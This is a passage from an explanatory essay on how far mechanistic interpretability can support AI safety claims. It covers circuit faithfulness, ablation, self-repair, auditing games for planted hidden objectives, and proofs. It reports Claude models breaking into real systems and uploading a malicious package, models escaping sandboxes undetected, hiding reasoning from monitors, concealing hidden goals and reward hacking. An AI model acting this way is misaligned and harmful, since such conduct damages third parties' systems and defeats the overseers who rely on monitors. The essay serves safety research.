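Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model adding up many small contributions. Suppose 20 connections each raise the logit of the right name by 1, and a total of 3 is enough for the right answer. Any three of the connections are then enough, so there are 1,140 possible three-connection circuits. They conclude that a circuit is one of many ways of doing the task, and that these circuits are active together in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over after an ablation.

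However, a circuit's success in isolation does not show that the intact model uses it in the same way. Chen and colleagues found a circuit of just three connections that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to head 10.7, then to the output. But head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which normally attend to "Mary" and lower its logit.

A likely explanation is that head 10.7 attends equally to every token when it receives no information about where to attend, and lowers the logit of every name in the prompt. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so if each mention lowers a name's logit by 1, the logit of "John" falls by 2 and that of "Mary" by 1. The circuit would then get the right answer by counting names, whereas in the full model the name movers copy the right name.

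Another reason different circuits can pass for the same task is that the tests require little. Chen and colleagues used another search method to compare circuits trained only to choose the right name with circuits trained to match the model's probabilities for every token. The least similar pair shared 6% of their connections when trained only on the name and 34% when trained on all the probabilities. A more demanding test rules out more alternatives, though several remain.

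### One task, several mechanisms

Different prompts for the same task may also use different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues found one circuit that served both sums and questions about boxes. About 28% of its connections were in both of the circuits for the individual tasks, 15% were only in the circuit for sums, and 55% were only in the circuit for boxes. The other 2% were in neither, so the search had mostly combined two existing circuits.

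Their comparison of indirect object variants was part of a larger study of 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models. For each variant, they found a circuit from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from the other variant. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. On the simplest task, completing a repeated sequence, the circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs, so changing the wording or length of a prompt doesn't always change the mechanism.

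Grouping prompts by the connections the model seems to use for them helps in clear cases. In all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the method put the two variants in different groups. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants, compared with two pairs under random grouping. For the remaining pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. A researcher can use it to identify tasks that may have several mechanisms, but then has to test whether they do.

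### Scores that depend on the ablation

A circuit's score also depends on how researchers ablate, or switch off, the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit for Mary and John, which had reproduced 87% of the model's preference for the right name. They ablated connections instead of whole heads, replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of an average, and ablated at every token instead of only where the circuit was inactive. Depending on these choices, the score could exceed 100% or fall below 0%. The version closest to the original claim about the circuit had a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the model did.

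Even the order of averaging and dividing affects a circuit's score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts, so a circuit can look accurate on average because its errors cancel out.

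Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. Their example is a small transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The circuit doesn't need this connection if ablation means replacing its activity with activity from another input, which changes nothing, but does need it if ablation means setting the activity to zero, which destroys the position information. Earlier researchers had run three search methods with replacement but judged them against the circuit defined by zeroing. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

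The same choice arises in the sentence about Mary and John. Replacing activity outside the circuit with an average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Setting that activity to zero removes this information, so the circuit has to supply it too. Both tests are reasonable, but a score of 87% on one is weak evidence of how the circuit would score on the other.

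### Parts that hide one another's work

Ablation can also misrepresent what a single component does, because of self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one layer of attention heads at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts. In the middle layers, changes in later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Another attention layer contributed more, and MLPs that normally lower the logit of the leading answer lowered it less. The model's training did not use dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause of self-repair.

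*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports the same tendency for single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Part of self-repair comes from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so normalisation slightly increases the effect of everything that remains. If the logit was 10, removing a contribution of 0.5 should leave 9.5, but a 2% increase from rescaling brings it to 9.69. In an ablation, this looks like another component taking over the head's function, although none has. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution.

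Self-repair is usually incomplete, so an important head still tends to stand out when researchers ablate it. A backup that does nothing until another head fails is harder to find. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that measuring each component in the intact model may not distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore ablate each head twice, once with the main heads working and once with them removed, and look for heads whose ablation has a larger effect the second time.

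The researchers tested the method on the three name mover heads for the Mary and John task, whose backups were already known. The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that measured only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, which caused similar damage, the method no longer found the backups. The method therefore detects what replaces a particular mechanism, but researchers have to know that mechanism first.

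Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a different account, in which the components that seem to take over were already active. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers gradually changed the signal in these neurons and measured the contribution E of later components, which followed a straight line:

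E = own + γλ.

Here λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is removed and −1 when it is reversed. The constant "own" is the component's baseline, and γ is the effect of the signal. If own is 0.5 and γ is −2, the component contributes −1.5 normally and 0.5 without the signal. Removing the signal only stopped the component from opposing it, but a researcher who compared just these two values might think the component had switched on to help.

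Of 81 components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. The researchers had selected components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not apply to components in general. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the Mary and John circuit also opposed the signal in this way. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a trace that includes negative links could predict much of what happens after an ablation. A trace of the intact model would not record backups that are truly inactive.

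Redundancy also makes it hard to check attribution graphs one feature at a time. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that ablating a single cross-layer transcoder feature usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect when ablated alone. If ablating a feature has no effect, the feature could be irrelevant, or other features could be serving the same function.

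### When several descriptions are enough

Méloux and colleagues discuss the possibility that an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps people predict or control a model. Physicists, for example, accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but give the same predictions.

This defence works only if the descriptions agree on everything anyone could test. The cross-layer transcoder and the hand-built network produce the same outputs but differ in what happens when e is zero, so the transcoder's description is wrong. The circuits that Chen and colleagues found may instead each describe only one of several mechanisms that contribute at once.

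Any accurate description is enough to predict answers to prompts like those already tested. A developer who wants to change a behaviour needs only one circuit, provided that intervening on it works in the full model. But a developer who wants to remove an ability may need to find more than one mechanism. Suppose two mechanisms each raise the logit of a dangerous answer by 4, and the model gives that answer whenever the total is at least 3. Removing one mechanism leaves a total of 4, so the model still gives the answer, and the developer has to find both.

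To predict when a safety method will fail, researchers need to know which mechanism the model relies on in the new conditions. They can sometimes find out with an intervention whose result depends on which candidate explanation is correct. In the earlier example of a coding model trained to stop making false claims about its programs, they could suppress the model's recognition of tests and see whether the false claims return.

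## What a partial explanation can support in a safety argument

A safety argument is a case, supported by evidence, that people can use an AI model in a stated way without serious harm. A partial explanation can show that a model has a hidden goal. Researchers have to find a mechanism, show by intervention that the model relies on it for natural inputs, and confirm that it produces the suspicious behaviour. To show that a model has no hidden goal, they would have to explain the whole model, because the goal could be in any part they left out.

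### What the missing 20% could hold

Suppose a model approves a payment if the logit for "approve" is higher than the logit for "reject", and an attribution graph explains 80% of the influence on the difference between them. Influence is measured in absolute values, so effects in opposite directions add to the total instead of cancelling. If the explained effects are +4.5 and −3.5, their total influence is 8 but their net effect is only +1. The unexplained influence is then 2. If all of it favours rejection, the overall effect is −1 and the model rejects the payment, although the explained part favours approval.

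The researcher would see the −2 in the error nodes, but would not know what caused it or whether it would be −10 on another prompt. The unexplained share can also be large on the prompts that matter, as it was when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request written with scrambled spelling.

A high average is even weaker evidence about rare inputs. Suppose an explanation accounts for 99% of a model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, but none of it on the one prompt in a million that triggers a hidden mechanism. The average is still 98.9999%. A random test of 10,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including one of these rare prompts, but a service that handles 100 million prompts a day would receive about 100 of them.

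If 10,000 random prompts produce no failures, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. This assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones people will send. A model that misbehaves only when it detects clear evidence that it isn't being tested would violate that assumption.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Auditing games measure how well investigators find a fault that someone else has planted. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model trained to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it did so. The teams did not know about this training, and three of the four found the hidden objective. Lindsey and colleagues later studied the same model with attribution graphs.

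Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recreated the model from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on documents describing 52 biases, then on pairs of answers that exploited the biases to different degrees, and finally on attempts to extract a confession. The last stage made confessions very rare. Asking the original model to write the user's next message had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text about "the assistant" had done so in 11.4%. Neither method worked on the new model.

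Among the 20 sparse autoencoder features most active at the start of the assistant's turn, the researchers still found one that fired when the model exploited a bias, for example by adding a country's population in brackets or urging the user to vote. In the original Llama model, the same feature had fired mainly on chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who relied on its label from the original model could easily have ignored it. The researchers don't know whether finding it would have helped a team win.

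Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) repeated the original game with AI agents, which can play it many times without remembering the answer. A single agent won 13% of the time. Agents often fixed on an early idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to winning. In one run, the agent guessed from internal features that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by talking to the model. The features only had to lead to a good guess, which the agent could test with ordinary prompts.

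The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the win rates may be too high for other models.

### A benchmark of 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on a much wider range of models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour with either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, and used two methods to discourage confessions, which gave 56 models. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

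With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It had a second AI system write many different openings for the model to continue as plain text. The table shows the average effect of five tools that read or change activations, including sparse autoencoders and steering.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confessions | Success with internal tools, compared with chat alone |
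|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples of concealment | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Conversations | Examples of concealment | Almost unchanged, at about 34% |
| Documents | Examples of concealment and of confession, with confession penalised | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Examples of concealment and of confession, with confession penalised | 3.8 points lower |

Internal tools sometimes helped a lot. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, though it succeeded in 15 with the best prompting tools. In other cases the agent had the evidence but did not use it well. In a model that cheated on programming tests, features for the format of competition problems were active, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding.

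These results count against the idea that internal evidence is always better. They provide little evidence about circuits, because none of the tools traced one. Prompting can also fail in situations the benchmark did not test. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game, in which access to a model's answers alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

The success rates also show how little a clean audit proves. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this sort, and uses an audit that finds such behaviours 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to

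(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%.

For the hardest group of models, on which the agent's average success rate was 22%, a clean audit would lower the chance of a fault only to 8%, while a confirmed discovery would raise it to nearly 100%. These figures assume that a natural fault is as easy to find as a planted one, but the narrow training used to plant faults may leave unusually clear traces.

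### Why Claude attacked real systems

In 2026, Anthropic investigated faults that nobody had planted. Several Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but it had been left open by mistake in the testing environment. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

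The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed this. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

Investigators tested the stated belief by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident without its context. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions during the incident. The investigators then edited the record to make the internet look more real and let the model continue. When the model resumed just before committing to the upload, the edits raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead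 about 45% of the time either way. Only a plain statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route.

If the model had attacked because it thought nothing was real, it should have attacked less often as it came to doubt this. The experiments did not show that drop, which counts against the model's explanation even though nobody traced a path through the network. They also suggest that its behaviour depended on how recently the investigators had reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed.

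Anthropic also examined the model's activations with natural language autoencoders and the T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. The autoencoders can produce made-up details and the T-lens gives only a score for each word, so the investigators treated agreement between them as meaningful evidence. The results weakly suggested that some of what Mythos 5 wrote was more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Researchers have more experience interpreting the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, so Anthropic trusts these more than the two tools or the edited replays.

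The investigation found no single root cause in training, but another experiment supports rewards for cheating as one possible contributor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 real environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it) and attacked other systems, while the same model before this training did nothing as severe. Rewarding a model for cheating can therefore cause this kind of behaviour, but the experiment does not establish that it caused the incidents.

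### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One set, which reviews written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated. Such failures are a reason to want evidence from inside the model. However, Neel Nanda argues in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) that internal evidence will not be reliable enough on its own either.

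Nanda no longer thinks that interpretability offers a realistic way to make very reliable safeguards for powerful AI. The argument for that view is that a deceptive system can say whatever people want to hear, but should find it harder to fake its own computation. Nanda thinks people who argue this way hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Interpretability tools make errors and miss features, and nobody has correct answers to check their results against. A capable system might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools could not read it.

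He is most doubtful about proving that a model is not misaligned, since nobody knows whether that would require understanding 90% of the model or 99.99%. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thinks that finding no sign of misalignment is only weak evidence that there is none. He makes an exception for large numbers of AI researchers, because he does not feel able to predict their progress.

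One commenter suggests a way to avoid having to prove that the unexplained part of a model is harmless. If researchers understood 99.9% of the model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception in it. Another commenter replies that existing explanations cover at most 20 to 50% of even the small parts of models they describe. Another reply is that "understood" parts can carry unexplained information. For example, a feature labelled "formal tone" might also carry other information in its exact strength. Parts that each make sense could also behave unexpectedly in combination.

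The proposal would work only if researchers used a much stricter standard of understanding than they do now, and if the model remained useful without its unexplained part. Today's models would lose much of their ability if that part were removed.

Nanda recommends combining several imperfect safeguards. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's reasoning misses 20% of attacks and a probe misses 40%. If they fail independently, together they miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. If the probe misses every attack that the monitor misses, they still miss 20%. Even a mediocre probe is worth adding if it fails on different attacks, and developers can often check this without knowing how the model computes what the probe reads. They have to test the combination on realistic attacks, because separate scores may not show whether both safeguards miss the same ones.

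Another commenter suggests that internal evidence may be more useful in commercial models than in research models. Companies work hard to make chatbots sound friendly, so a chatbot's answers may reveal less than those of a model trained for an experiment. Training may have done less to make the chatbot's activations look harmless. This is a conjecture, and it would no longer hold if developers trained models against the monitors that read those activations.

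### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Nanda expected a model's written reasoning to remain useful for hard tasks, because a model working at the limit of its ability would need to write down intermediate steps. That protection is getting weaker. In May 2026, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might deteriorate. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

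*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report from 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. The report adds that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words.

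In another test, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped without raising an alarm in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

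When a model solves a 40-minute problem without writing anything, the only record of the intermediate steps is in its activations. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. If the model plans without writing, the monitor can review only its actions. This makes tools that read activations more valuable, but they are still incomplete. A probe finds only what someone trained it to find, and the Jacobian lens misses concepts that have no one-word name.

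### Proofs that use a mechanism

Turning an explanation into a mathematical proof can give a stronger guarantee. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) does this for small transformers that read several numbers and output the largest. A model that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running it on all of them would prove how accurate it is, but this quickly becomes impossible as vocabularies and prompts grow. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens.

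Knowing the mechanism can shorten the proof. In a simplified version, an attention head gives larger numbers higher scores and copies whatever it attends to. Suppose the weights show that every number scores at least 3 more than any smaller one. The largest of four numbers then gets at least

e³ / (e³ + 3) ≈ 87%

of the attention. If copying a number with full attention adds 10 to its logit, the right answer gets at least 8.7. The other three numbers share at most 13% of the attention, so no wrong answer gets more than 1.3. The model must be right on every input. To confirm the gap in scores, one has to check only 2,016 pairs of numbers instead of 16.8 million inputs.

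*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A checking program V takes the model's weights θ and an explanation E, and calculates a guaranteed minimum:

accuracy ≥ V(θ, E).

If the gap in scores is too small for some pair, the program counts the inputs it cannot settle as mistakes, even if the model gets them right. A poor explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false. This is an advantage over a test of behavioural faithfulness, which a wrong circuit can pass. The guaranteed minimum accuracy also measures the quality of the explanation, since a more faithful one allows a higher minimum or a shorter proof.

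The main obstacle is the part of the weights that the explanation treats as noise. In the example, the right answer leads by at least 8.7 − 1.3 = 7.4. Suppose 100 small unexplained effects can each change the lead by 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are random, they typically change it by about 0.1 × √100 = 1. But a proof has to assume the worst case, a change of 10, so it can no longer guarantee the answer. Gross and colleagues found that such errors compound through the calculation, and they suggest that researchers may have to accept guarantees about typical cases instead.

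Their models have one attention layer, no MLPs and no normalisation. By their own account, they found preliminary evidence that understanding a model shortens proofs about it. They could not shorten one part of the calculation much, and they learned nothing substantially new about the models from the proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* lists two later papers that use the method, one from 2024 and one from 2025. Nobody has come close to applying it to a leading chatbot.

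Even if researchers could guarantee a large model's average accuracy, that would not be enough for some purposes. A model guaranteed to be at least 99.9% accurate on the 16.8 million inputs above could still make up to 16,800 mistakes. Researchers would also need to define a mistake precisely, which is easy when the task is finding the largest of four numbers but hard when the concern is deception.

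### Flagging unfamiliar reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is another way to use an incomplete explanation. Researchers record how a model produces its answers on inputs they trust, then flag answers the model seems to have produced differently. They don't have to know what the new mechanism is.

Suppose a model approves payments, and on trusted examples a path from the feature "amount is within the limit" contributes about 5 of the 6 points in favour of approval. If a new approval also scores 6 but gets only 0.5 from this path, something else contributed the other 5.5, and a person should review it. The unexplained part of the computation weakens a claim that the model lacks some mechanism, but here an increase in that part can be used to detect unusual approvals.

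Most detectors don't have a traced path to work with and instead measure how unusual the activations are. One standard measure is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the new activation vector, μ is the average on trusted inputs, and Σ records how the activations vary together. Suppose two features have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. When both are 1.5, d² is about 2.4. When one is 1.5 and the other is −1.5, it is 45, although each value on its own is ordinary.

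Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors using many internal measurements and scoring rules on models given hidden quirks. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They concluded that the technique may be useful where mistakes have minor consequences but is probably not ready for high-stakes use.

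A detector will treat a hidden mechanism as normal if that mechanism was already active in the trusted examples. It may also flag unusual but harmless requests. In the service with 100 million prompts a day, 100 of them dangerous, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts would raise about 100,000 false alarms daily. Even if it caught every dangerous prompt, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

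### Matching the claim to the explanation

Safety claims differ in how much of a model an explanation has to cover, and in whether anyone can currently supply it.

| Claim | What it needs | How far researchers have got |
|---|---|---|
| This model has a hidden goal | One mechanism or feature, confirmed by its effects on behaviour | Auditors have found planted goals |
| This bad action had a certain cause | A trace of that case, or experiments that vary the suspected cause | Experiments ruled out simple accounts of Claude's attacks, but internal evidence was weak |
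| This monitor catches most attacks of a known type | A reliable correlation, tested on the inputs it will meet in use | Probes can do this on some tasks |
| This fix will hold in new conditions | The mechanism the model relies on in those conditions, at least in outline | Possible for some narrow behaviours |
| The model has lost a dangerous ability | Every mechanism that could supply the ability | Unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it |
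| The model never fails on a defined set of inputs | A proof, or an explanation with no gaps that matter on that set | Proofs for very small models |
| The model has no hidden goal | An account of the whole model on every input | Nobody has done this |

A monitor can rely on a correlation as long as developers keep checking it against new attacks. A fix may need only a coarse causal explanation, and tracing every head and neuron could add little. The last three claims are much harder to support because a single overlooked mechanism can make them false.

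Developers who can't support one of these claims can often make a narrower one. If they can't show that a model has no hidden goal, they could report how often their audit finds planted goals, how many realistic attacks their monitors miss, and what damage the model could do with the access it has. One commenter on Nanda's essay notes that research on AI control, which looks for ways to use models safely even if they are deceptive, relies mostly on showing that a model can't do certain things. For example, a model that doesn't have the credentials for a payment system, and can't obtain them, can't steal money through it, whatever its goals. But Claude Mythos 5 found credentials during its exercise and used them to reach the internet, so this kind of argument depends on testing the barriers as well as the model.
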